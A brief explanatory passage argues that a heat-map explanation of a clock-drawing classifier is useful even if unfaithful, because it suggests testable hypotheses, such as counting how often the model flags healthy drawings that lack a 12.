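An explanation can help even if it is sometimes wrong, because it can suggest what to test next. If a heat map suggests that the drawing model relies on a missing 12, researchers can collect clock drawings without a 12 from healthy people and count how many the model flags. The count would be reliable evidence about the model, whether or not the heat map was faithful.
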